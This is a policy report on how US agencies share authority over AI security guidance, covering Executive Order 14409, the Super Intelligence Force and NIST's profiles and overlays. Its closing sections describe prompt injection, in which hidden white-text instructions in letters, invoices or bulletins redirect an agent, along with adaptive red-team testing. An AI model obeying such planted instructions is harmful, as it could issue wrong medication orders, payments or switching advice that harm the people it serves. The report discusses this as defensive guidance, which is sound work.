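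Recent presidential instructions have increased the overlap. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, mainly covers AI in national security work. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing and technical support, which NIST's AI centre and CISA also offer in some form.

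Under a 1979 executive order, agencies that cannot agree which of them has jurisdiction over an activity can take the question to the Attorney General. This would help if two agencies claimed the power to inspect AI developers. It would do little to settle the disagreement over the 180-day and 30-day rules, because both agencies have the right to publish advice and disagree only about what it should contain.

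Another proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector and give it a lead agency. The government recognises 16 such sectors, including energy and health care, but AI is not one of them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends adding AI, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Developers would then know which agency to call first. But a hospital that only uses AI would still belong to the health sector, so the change would not settle whose advice on chatbots it should follow.

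### Executive Order 14409, task by task

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with the use of AI in cyberattacks and in defence against them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns each task to one or more officials and often names others they must consult.

| Task | Lead | Others named | Due in 2026 |
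|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None | 2 July |
| Prioritise the defence of the military's systems | Secretary of Defense | None | 2 July |
| Release binding directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies, and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | OMB, National Security Adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
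| Form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money to support AI that detects flaws | OMB | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None | 1 August |
| Build a classified test of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), President's science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
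| Determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director, other Defense officials | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Same as for the classified test | 1 August |
| Prioritise prosecuting crimes that involve AI | Attorney General | None | Ongoing |

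The Congressional Research Service lists six bodies for the voluntary framework, but the order gives them unequal roles. Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework, and they only have to consult NIST and the science adviser. The sixth body, the Department of Defense, is the NSA's parent department. The order does not define consultation, but the word ordinarily means that the lead agencies must ask for NIST's opinion and may reject it.

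The order also has no tie-breaking rule for the three joint leads. If Treasury wanted a short test that banks could quickly understand and the NSA wanted a longer one, neither could overrule the other. The order is clearer about covered frontier models, since the NSA's director makes the determination after hearing from others. But the wording could mean that the director sets the general threshold or judges each model against it. Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, interprets it as judging individual models in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

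The Congressional Research Service found that the order leaves unclear which organisations should carry out certain technical activities, including developing the benchmarking process, and with what resources. The Service's own task list puts the NSA first for that process and omits Treasury, which the order names as a joint lead. Agency staff reading the same text could easily disagree about who leads the process.

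Funding is another difficulty, because the order relies on existing budgets. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. A lead agency without a budget for the task has to borrow staff from the agencies it is meant to coordinate, which gives those agencies more influence over the result than the order suggests.

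#### What the agencies delivered

NSPM-12, issued ten days after the order, reorganised the committee responsible for the first task. Treasury's clearinghouse probably became Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. ASHE describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

The voluntary framework is harder to assess. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had said it had reached a safety testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but had not made the agreement public. So other agencies cannot check their own public guidance against it, and a company outside the agreement cannot tell what the government expects. Secrecy is easier to justify for the hacking benchmark, since publishing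 the test questions would help developers train their models specifically to do well on them and might help attackers.

Several of the remaining tasks are only to "prioritize" something, so no single document would show that the Secretary of Defense or the Attorney General had finished them.

#### The lead on paper and the lead in practice

The order gave Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST, but the department soon made the most consequential decision about access to a model. On 12 June, the day the President signed NSPM-12, it used an export-control power to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

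An executive order can direct an agency's work but cannot remove powers that Congress has given it, and Order 14409 expressly preserves them. The three joint leads could therefore design a voluntary framework while Commerce used a compulsory power on the same companies. Five Democratic senators wrote about the episode on 4 August, three days after the framework was due, in a letter that appears in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but objected to its opaque, case-by-case process. Among other things, they asked which agencies evaluate risks and make decisions, and what roles seven named bodies play.

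NIST's AI centre also became more important than the order implied. Horizon noted in June that the centre's future role in testing looked uncertain, and that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models rather than the NSA. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists and can use classified knowledge of foreign hackers. But a civilian centre can publish more of its methods, which other agencies need in order to write compatible guidance. By October, Johnson described CAISSI as the administration's main body for evaluating and testing models.

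Its agreements with developers and experience of testing probably mattered as much as its place in the order. An agency choosing a lead for new guidance should therefore consider who has the staff and working relationships to do the job, as well as the legal power. If the lead lacks that staff and those relationships, another agency usually does the work without clear responsibility for it.

### Four tools for sharing authority

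In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that Congress often gives related powers to several agencies, sometimes for good reasons, and that merging agencies would not eliminate the problem of overlap. They compared the efficiency, effectiveness and accountability of the main tools for managing it: duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and direction from the White House.

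Most of their examples come from regulation, where agencies make binding rules that courts can review. Guidance is easier to change, so coordinating it should take less effort. But it is also easier for an agency to publish guidance without consulting anyone, and a reader who finds two conflicting recommendations usually can't challenge them in court.

#### Duties to consult

A duty to consult requires an agency to ask for another agency's views before it acts. This takes little effort and keeps one agency responsible for the result. For example, an agency drafting the 180-day rule would learn before issuing it that another agency was about to recommend 30 days.

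The weakness of consultation is that the lead agency could publish the 180-day rule despite objections. Consultation can also come when the draft is nearly final, or become a formality in which nobody reads the replies. Executive Order 14409 uses this weak form and does not require the lead agencies to explain why they rejected an opinion.

Congress has imposed stronger consultation requirements elsewhere. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a hydropower dam, it must adopt the recommendations of fish and wildlife agencies or publish its reasons for rejecting them. A similar duty would suit AI guidance. The strongest form requires the other agency's consent, which prevents conflicts more reliably but lets one agency delay a document for months. A duty to explain is probably better for urgent advice about an attack under way.

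#### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between agencies about who does what. It can be much more detailed than a statute. For instance, NIST and CISA could agree that NIST leads on how developers test AI agents and CISA leads on how infrastructure owners respond when an agent misbehaves. The staff who know where their work overlaps can draft the memorandum, and they can change it without going to Congress.

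These agreements are usually hard to enforce, because courts will rarely order an agency to honour one and a new agency head may ignore a predecessor's promise. They also go out of date, especially when a body changes its name or loses the staff who were supposed to do the work. If the agencies don't publish an agreement, outsiders cannot tell when one of them breaks it. In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, drew on Freeman and Rossi's work when it urged agencies to publish important agreements.

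#### Joint policymaking

In joint policymaking, two or more agencies decide on the substance of a policy together. Freeman and Rossi's leading example is the 2010 car standards. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. Emissions and fuel economy are closely related because burning less fuel releases less carbon dioxide. The agencies wrote their rules together so that a manufacturer could meet both with one fleet.

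Joint guidance helps readers most because the agencies resolve the conflict before publication. But joint work takes more staff time than consultation, and either agency can refuse to finish. The agencies may also hide a disagreement behind wording vague enough for both to accept. The extra time is easier to justify where the same organisations will read both agencies' advice and an error would have serious consequences.

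#### Direction from the White House

The President or a White House office can name a lead agency, set a deadline and settle disputes between agencies. OMB already does something similar when it circulates drafts of major regulations and works through other agencies' objections. White House direction is often the fastest way to end a deadlock, and sometimes the only way, because department heads have no authority over one another.

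However, senior officials have little time for technical detail, and disputes compete with their other work for attention. A new President can also change direction. An executive order of October 2023 set out a coordinated federal approach to AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Order 14409 were similar to those in the rescinded order, so agencies had to restart work that had lost its mandate. But some presidential directives last much longer. The 1990 directive on national security systems remained in place for 36 years.

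#### Choosing between them

A short public agreement is a sensible starting point for agencies that often write about the same subjects. It should name a lead agency for each topic, give the other agency a fixed time to comment (perhaps ten working days), and require a written answer to serious objections. It should also set an expiry date and name an official to decide when the agencies cannot agree. The agencies can then keep joint drafting for the few subjects that justify it, and the White House need only decide disputes that staff have already reduced to a clear choice.

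The National Cyber Director, the President's adviser on cybersecurity policy, could plausibly settle disputes about security. The Director's office was involved in most of the cybersecurity tasks in Order 14409 and reportedly led much of the order's drafting, according to Horizon. But the office has only a few dozen staff, and it would be an odd choice to settle many safety disputes, such as how often a hospital should check a diagnostic model for errors.

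### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It has four leaders, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate Federal Efforts*:

- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of Defense
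- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

The Force reports to the President and to the White House Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles. The announcement charged it with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This remit is broader than reconciling agencies' advice, which the announcement did not specifically assign to it. But its access to the President makes it the most obvious place to take a dispute that agencies cannot settle themselves.

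The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

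Several agencies are already involved in incident reporting. CISA collects reports of attacks, sector regulators may have their own reporting rules, and the October key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting by developers. If the Force adds a new reporting channel without changing the existing ones, a water company may have to complete another form during an attack.

#### The missing agencies

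Criticism of CISA's absence began the day after the announcement, with Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' warnings that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already has relationships with those operators, while the Force's leaders come from agencies that mostly do other things.

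The evidence covers only CISA's place in the Force's leadership and public discussions, so its staff may still contribute in less visible ways. CISA also kept its legal powers and its tasks under Order 14409, and it issued the key practices on incidents with NIST and the NSA 12 days after the Force's announcement. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names no one from CISA among the officials at the Force's December meeting with AI companies.

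A seat would not solve CISA's problems. The agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The President's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, had a confirmation hearing scheduled for 19 November. Critics could see the cuts as a reason to give CISA more support, while the White House might see them as a reason to rely on other agencies. If the Force assigns CISA more work without more staff, the agency will have to drop something else.

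None of the Force's four leaders comes from CISA, from Commerce, which houses NIST and its AI centre, or from Treasury, which has a leading part in three of the tasks in Order 14409. The Force could settle a dispute between NIST and CISA without a leader from either agency's parent department. Leaders from outside those departments may find it easier to be impartial, but they will need someone to explain the technical disagreement and how it affects readers.

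#### What the senators asked for

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have asked the Force for a clearer division of labour. In their first letter, sent on 13 October to Clayton and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, they called for a coordinated response based on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted NIST, including CAISSI, to speed up its standards work and have the budget and expertise for it. They also wanted CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to test models independently, with qualified outside testers adding to that work.

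Their letter of 17 November, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, is more specific about AI and cybersecurity. NIST would work with other agencies, industry and researchers to develop guidance, evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools. CISA would help banks, hospitals, utilities and other organisations adopt those tools. NIST would also lead on security standards for AI agents that find and repair software flaws, including limits on the agents' access and continuous monitoring of their actions.

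The senators asked for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities" and specify milestones, resources and authorities. They also proposed a national challenge to use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, with NIST measuring how quickly and reliably the fixes work. They would have NIST write the guidance and CISA help people adopt it, which fits what each agency does well. This division would leave some decisions open, such as whether CISA could alter NIST's text for small utilities that cannot follow all of it. The letter has no legal force, but its support from both parties suggests what Congress might accept.

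#### Company standards due in January

The Force's most concrete work so far concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up controls that monitor their models, an internal team to verify those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee remediation. The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the companies on 3 December.

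By 31 December 2026, according to Stan, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. All these commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

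Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would assess. The published commitments also do not name a federal body to write or check the standards, so six companies could produce six different minimum standards. For example, one might treat an agent's attempt to reach an outside network as a serious incident, while another might only log it.

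Federal agencies can already offer the companies material from the October key practices. The Force could ask CAISSI to lead in comparing the companies' drafts with those practices and to collect comments from the NSA and CISA. If all three sent separate suggestions, the companies could receive conflicting advice about standards that are supposed to be a common minimum.

### The coordination bodies Congress created in 2021

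The Force is not the first federal body meant to coordinate work on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* lists the bodies the Act established, including an Initiative Office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee.

The Initiative Office, part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, mainly supports the interagency committee and serves as a contact point for federal AI activities. The committee coordinates research, education and workforce training. The science office's director leads it with a representative of Commerce, the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy, who changes each year. The advisory committee brings in people from outside government. The initiative's authority expires in 2031,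 after ten years, unless Congress renews it.

These bodies have a firmer legal basis than the Force and closer ties to the agencies that do technical work. A President can dissolve the Force by announcement, whereas abolishing the Initiative Office would take an act of Congress, though an administration can still leave a statutory office with hardly any staff. The Force has higher-ranking leaders and direct access to the President, which should help it get decisions quickly. It also deals with current security problems, while the 2021 bodies focused mainly on research.

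Neither arrangement gives anyone a clear duty to reconcile conflicting advice to private companies. The same defence bill created the National Cyber Director, whose legal role in coordinating cybersecurity policy is closer to such a duty but covers only security. Congress could name an official to settle disputes over AI guidance, set a deadline for each decision, and require the official to publish the reasons.

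The pending Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell and the Republican senator Todd Young reintroduced in February 2026, would authorise NIST's AI centre in law to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). This would make the centre a more dependable lead, since a new Commerce Secretary could not simply close it. But CISA and the NSA would still not have to follow its advice when writing their own guidance.

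## Separating general advice from advice for one sector or risk

Once agencies agree on who leads, they still have to decide how much of the advice the lead can write for everyone. Domain-agnostic guidance should hold for an AI system wherever people use it, so one body can write it once, as a common core. Domain-specific guidance covers one sector or one kind of risk and needs writers who know that sector or risk. Hospitals won't see general advice that appears only in a banking document and will write their own version, while banking advice in the core burdens readers it doesn't apply to.

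### Two meanings of "domain"

A domain can be a sector, such as medicine, finance, energy or defence, or a kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Agencies use the word both ways, sometimes in the same document. In its March 2026 presentation to an advisory committee, NIST described testing models for dangerous abilities in the "cyber, chemical, and biological domains". Under "domain-specific efforts" it listed pilot projects in cybersecurity and manufacturing, and roundtables on what keeps health care, finance and education from adopting AI. The presentation therefore treats cybersecurity both as a risk and as a sector that AI might make more productive.

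Sector guidance is mostly for organisations that use AI, and a sector's regulator usually knows their work better than NIST does. Guidance on weapons risks is mostly for developers, because an organisation such as a hospital has little control over whether a commercial chatbot will explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Cyber risk concerns both groups, because developers have to protect their models from theft and every user has to protect the systems it connects to those models.

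The type of AI system is separate from both sector and risk. An agent that can send email needs different safeguards from a model that only predicts when a pump will fail, whether they are used in a bank or a factory. The key practices on incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA are general in this sense, even though they apply mainly to highly capable agents. A core of general guidance can therefore include chapters for different types of system.

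### A test for placing a recommendation

To place a recommendation, imagine moving the same AI system, with the same tools and permissions, from one organisation to a very different one. If the recommendation stays the same, it depends on the system alone and belongs in the core. If it changes, the reason should be one of three things:

- the consequences of failure: an error in a summary of meeting notes wastes an hour, but an error in a summary of a patient's allergies can kill
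- the operating environment: an office can restart a server overnight, but a control computer in a power station may have to run for months between planned shutdowns
- a legal duty: a bank that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, so it needs a model whose decisions it can explain

Many recommendations combine general and sector-specific advice, and the drafter should separate the two. "Keep records of an agent's actions for long enough to investigate an attack" can go in the core. How many days to keep the records and who may read them belong in the sector document. NIST's catalogue of security controls already works this way, since many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in.

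The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, uses a related idea in a framework it issued to its examiners in November. OCC (2026) suggests ranking uses of AI by their potential consequences, the authority the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start a payment may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Authority and oversight depend on how the bank sets up its system, so a general core can cover them, but judging the consequences of a mistaken payment requires knowledge of banking.

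How well the test works depends on how much the drafter knows about other sectors. "Shut the system down at once if you suspect an attack" could be dangerous advice for a system that helps control a power grid, though it sounds universal to someone who has worked only in offices. A drafter can catch such mistakes by showing each proposed core sentence to people from two unlike sectors, such as health care and utilities, and asking whether they could follow it unchanged.

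### How a profile adapts a core

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a core of this kind. Its outcomes describe what an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its software, and leave the method open. A profile adapts the list to one setting in roughly four steps:

1. The authors define the setting and the readers.
2. They ask people who work in that setting which outcomes matter most there.
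3. They rank the outcomes and add a note wherever the setting changes what an outcome involves.
4. Each organisation compares its own practices with the ranked list and decides what to fix first.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, is a preliminary draft that adapts the framework to AI, written after a public workshop and three working sessions. It covers three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to protect other systems ("Defend"), and countering attacks that use AI, such as convincing fraudulent emails ("Thwart"). An organisation without AI systems may still need the advice under "Thwart".

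The draft applies the framework to a technology rather than a sector. Its examples of systems to secure include those that forecast a restaurant's demand, set an insurer's prices and balance a power grid's load. Megas and colleagues assume readers already have a cybersecurity programme. They cover only cybersecurity, so a restaurant would find nothing on whether its forecasts are fair or accurate.

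A sector body could repeat the four steps with the Cyber AI Profile as its starting list. Utilities, for instance, might rank recovery outcomes higher and add a note that staff must be able to run the equipment by hand when the AI system is unavailable. They would not need to rewrite the general notes on protecting training data.

NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure would sit between the core and the individual sectors. It builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers safety and reliability as well as security. In their concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list several needs common to infrastructure operators, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and graceful degradation (a system under stress loses its functions gradually and alerts its supervisors). They also plan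 to reconcile the definitions that AI specialists and infrastructure engineers use, and they invite readers to report contradictions in existing guidance. All the infrastructure sectors could share this layer, so water companies and railways would have less guidance to write for themselves.

### How an overlay adapts a core

A profile mostly ranks results, whereas an overlay changes the instructions for individual security controls. NIST explains on the project's use-case page that an overlay's author can select controls from a catalogue, modify their wording, add guidance for a particular use and fill in details the controls leave blank.

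NIST (2026) set out its procedure for AI in an annotated outline in January. Staff first match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy with controls in SP 800-53 that could prevent or limit them. They then identify the controls an organisation should already have. NIST assumes these are the "moderate" baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, staff adapt the selected controls to each use. The first overlay covers predictive AI used to forecast equipment failures and to screen job applicants.

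The outline covers 11 sample controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. One of the five is least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access needed for the job. In its added text, NIST extends the rule to software and AI agents, and suggests separate identities for the programs that train a model, run it and monitor it. Another control, on vulnerability scanning, leaves the frequency blank. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation sets based on its own risk assessment.

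A utility could then add its own layer. It might keep NIST's first two occasions for scanning but restrict scans of old control equipment to planned shutdowns, because scanning can make some of that equipment fail. It would also have to reconsider starting from the moderate baseline, which is probably too low for a system whose failure could black out a city and for some hospital equipment. The general overlay would still save work, but the sector would first have to add the controls that NIST left out because it was thinking of less critical systems.

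### Where the NIST projects stand

None of the three projects had produced a final document by early December 2026.

| Project | Latest text | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, now the Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November | Initial public draft, no date |
| Control overlays, renamed in October 2026 | Outline of the predictive AI overlay, January 2026 | Still the newest draft on 2 December | First full drafts, planned for the end of June 2026 |
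| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, 7 April 2026 | Apparently no draft since | Draft, no date |

The profile has had the most outside review. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* reports that NIST held a second workshop in January, then three online sessions in April and May on the profile's contents and usability. The overlay project has published less. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records the new name, adopted on 20 October, but lists no draft after the January outline.

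The overlays are well behind schedule. In June 2025 Martin Stanley of NIST expected to release one overlay within six months to a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025). NIST later aimed for a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then for the end of June 2026. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The volume on agents is planned last, although organisations lack finished guidance for agents more than for any other type of system.

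### Three sector documents and the core

While NIST worked on the core, other agencies published their own documents. Three of these documents, for defence, banking and industrial equipment, differ widely in how closely they follow NIST.

#### Defence

The Department of Defense's tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) stays closest to NIST's general procedure for managing the risks of a computer system, in which the owner judges how much harm a failure would do, selects and tests controls, and obtains an official's authorisation to operate. The guide repeats this procedure and applies it to the stages of an AI system's life. It mainly adds tables that link threats at each stage to recommended controls, drawing heavily on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

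The department uses NIST's names for the controls but selects them by a different rule. Since October 2023 it has required all its organisations to use the control selections for national security systems, even for ordinary office systems. NIST's overlays will assume the moderate civilian baseline. A contractor that runs the same model for the department and for a civilian agency may therefore find that one system lacks a control NIST treats as already in place, or that the other already has a control NIST tells it to add. The two approaches differ in their starting points more than they contradict each other, and a short table of the mismatched controls would resolve most of the problem.

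The guide also does not cover how well an AI system should perform, which the department handles in a separate toolkit, or "zero trust", a security approach in which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. These omissions keep the guide from repeating advice that applies to every military system, with or without AI.

#### Banking

The OCC's framework resembles a guide to supervision more than a security overlay. It has 16 components, including governance, privacy, vendors, testing and cybersecurity. Much of it repeats themes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but with examples from lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, the bank should manage the result as credit risk, using its existing staff and limits.

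The OCC's November framework helps to fill a gap in earlier guidance. On 17 April 2026 the OCC updated its advice on managing the risks of mathematical models, in coordination with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. But Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said the Fed's version applies only to traditional models and basic AI. It does not cover generative AI or agents. The three regulators announced plans to ask for comments on how banks manage the risks of AI models, but the OCC issued its framework on its own.

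A bank may now have to use both documents for one system. For example, the April guidance would cover a conventional model that scores payments for fraud, while the November framework would be more relevant to an agent that uses the score to decide whether to freeze an account. The documents do not obviously conflict, but the bank has to decide where the model ends and the agent begins. A bank supervised by the Federal Reserve instead of the OCC has no obvious equivalent of the November framework.

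The framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Banks will probably still study the framework closely, as they did the 2011 guidance on model risk.

#### Industrial equipment

CISA's advice on AI in industrial control systems contains the most material missing from NIST's security documents. CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA, Australia's cyber security centre and other partners in December 2025. It covers the use of AI with computers that run physical equipment, such as turbines, pumps and railway signals. The agencies repeat general advice on secure development, governance and testing, but add advice on keeping a human in charge, planning for safe failure and preserving the skills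 operators need to work without AI. They also warn against relying on large language models for safety decisions, and prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network.

The Cyber AI Profile lists automated lockdown among the ways AI could speed up the response to an attack. Locking a suspicious account for an hour is a nuisance in an office, but in a power station it could stop an operator from adjusting a generator during an emergency. The Profile presents lockdown only as an opportunity, so it does not strictly conflict with the sector guidance, but a utility that bought a product to follow the Profile could easily breach that guidance. The core would be safer with one more clause advising readers to check what else an automatic response might interrupt.

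### Risk domains and the TRAINS taskforce

Whether advice on weapons risks belongs in general or specialized guidance depends partly on who knows enough about the hazard to write it. Any competent tester can follow the rule that a test should run many times because a model's answers vary. But it takes a specialist, and sometimes classified information, to tell whether a model's answer about a chemical reaction would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook.

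NIST's AI centre, CAISI, brings in that knowledge through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. According to NIST's March presentation, the other members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security (including CISA), the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's stated goals are to carry out joint research and testing of models, use each agency's expertise in evaluations, and pass the findings to national security agencies that can use them.

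NIST's public description is brief, but a test of biological risks probably divides the work as follows. Biologists from the specialist agencies identify the steps in producing a pathogen where most amateurs fail, then write questions about those steps and a scoring guide. CAISSI runs the questions on the model, both with its safeguards in place and after trying to bypass them. Its agreements with developers waive the terms of service that normally forbid such attempts. The biologists judge the answers. CAISSI can then share the results confidentially with the developer, which may fix any weaknesses before release.

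An agency can also share classified knowledge with a developer in a reduced form. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described how the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, gave it a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than nuclear power or medicine. The agency had prepared the list to be shared with the company's engineers, and Anthropic used it to build a filter without seeing the classified information behind the list.

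The public core for risk domains should therefore explain the method, including how to choose a sample, report uncertainty and test a model with its safeguards off. The test questions and their answers belong in restricted annexes, for the same reasons that justify keeping the hacking benchmark secret.

The taskforce coordinates tests, and its stated goals do not include sector guidance. Its member list includes no bank supervisor, and its health member funds and conducts research but does not regulate medical devices. If a test uncovers a weakness that affects hospital software, someone has to decide whether to tell the FDA, and how much. A short unclassified summary after each relevant test, naming the sector agencies that should read it, would keep those agencies informed with little effort.

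Some of CAISSI's security testing doesn't depend on secrets. To study how hidden instructions can hijack an agent, its staff built a copy of a Google office suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They have published early results and released an improved version of the test code. They also built a system that generates attacks, keeps the most successful ones and modifies them further. The staff concluded that standard benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. That finding applies to agents in any sector, so it belongs in the core guidance.

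### Hidden instructions in a hospital, a bank and a power utility

Prompt injection is a good way to try out the placement test because the same attack can reach very different organisations. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to read referral letters and draft medication orders. A bank has an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. A power utility has an assistant that reads manufacturers' maintenance bulletins and advises operators on which equipment to switch off. In each case, an attacker hides instructions in the document as white text on a white page, which the model reads but the staff do not see.

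The following six sentences could go in the core, because they would be the same for all three:

1. Assume that any file or message from outside may contain instructions to the model.
2. Check incoming material for hidden text and commands, but do not rely on the check alone.
3. Give the system only the data and tools it needs for the current task.
4. Before any high-consequence action, have a person or a separate program check it against a source the model did not produce.
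5. Record inputs, actions and approvals for long enough to investigate an attack.
6. Test the defences with attackers who change their methods, and repeat the tests when the model changes.

The second sentence resembles a control in NIST's January outline, on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST compares the check to detecting SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Programmers can largely prevent that attack by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model receives its instructions and the outside text as one stream, so no filter can separate them reliably. NIST wrote the outline for predictive AI, where the comparison works better. For language models, the core has to rely more on the third and fourth sentences, which limit the damage when an unauthorised instruction gets through.

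The core leaves four matters open, and each sector document would need a sentence on each.

| Matter | Hospital | Bank | Power utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside material | Accept letters from any clinic, but give the model only the text visible on the page | Accept invoices only from registered suppliers, and hold the rest for staff | Accept bulletins only with the manufacturer's digital signature |
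| High-consequence actions | A clinician compares each drafted medication order with the original letter | A second employee confirms new account details by calling a number already on file | An operator checks switching advice against instruments the model cannot alter |
| Stopping safely | Turn off the assistant but keep patient records available | Suspend the agent's payments and let staff process urgent ones | Disconnect the assistant and leave equipment under its normal controls |
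| Records | Keep full prompts for 30 days and a version without names for 180 | Keep approvals for as long as banking law requires | Keep prompts with equipment logs, so that investigators can match the times |

The first row differs mainly because of the operating environment. NIST's outline lists restricting input to trusted sources as a possible control. A utility with a dozen equipment suppliers can apply it strictly, but a hospital cannot turn away a patient for being referred by a clinic it has never dealt with. The next two rows differ because of the consequences, since a bank can sometimes recover a payment but a hospital cannot undo a fatal dose. Legal duties explain much of the last row, and the hospital's figures reuse the compromise between the imagined 180-day and 30-day rules.

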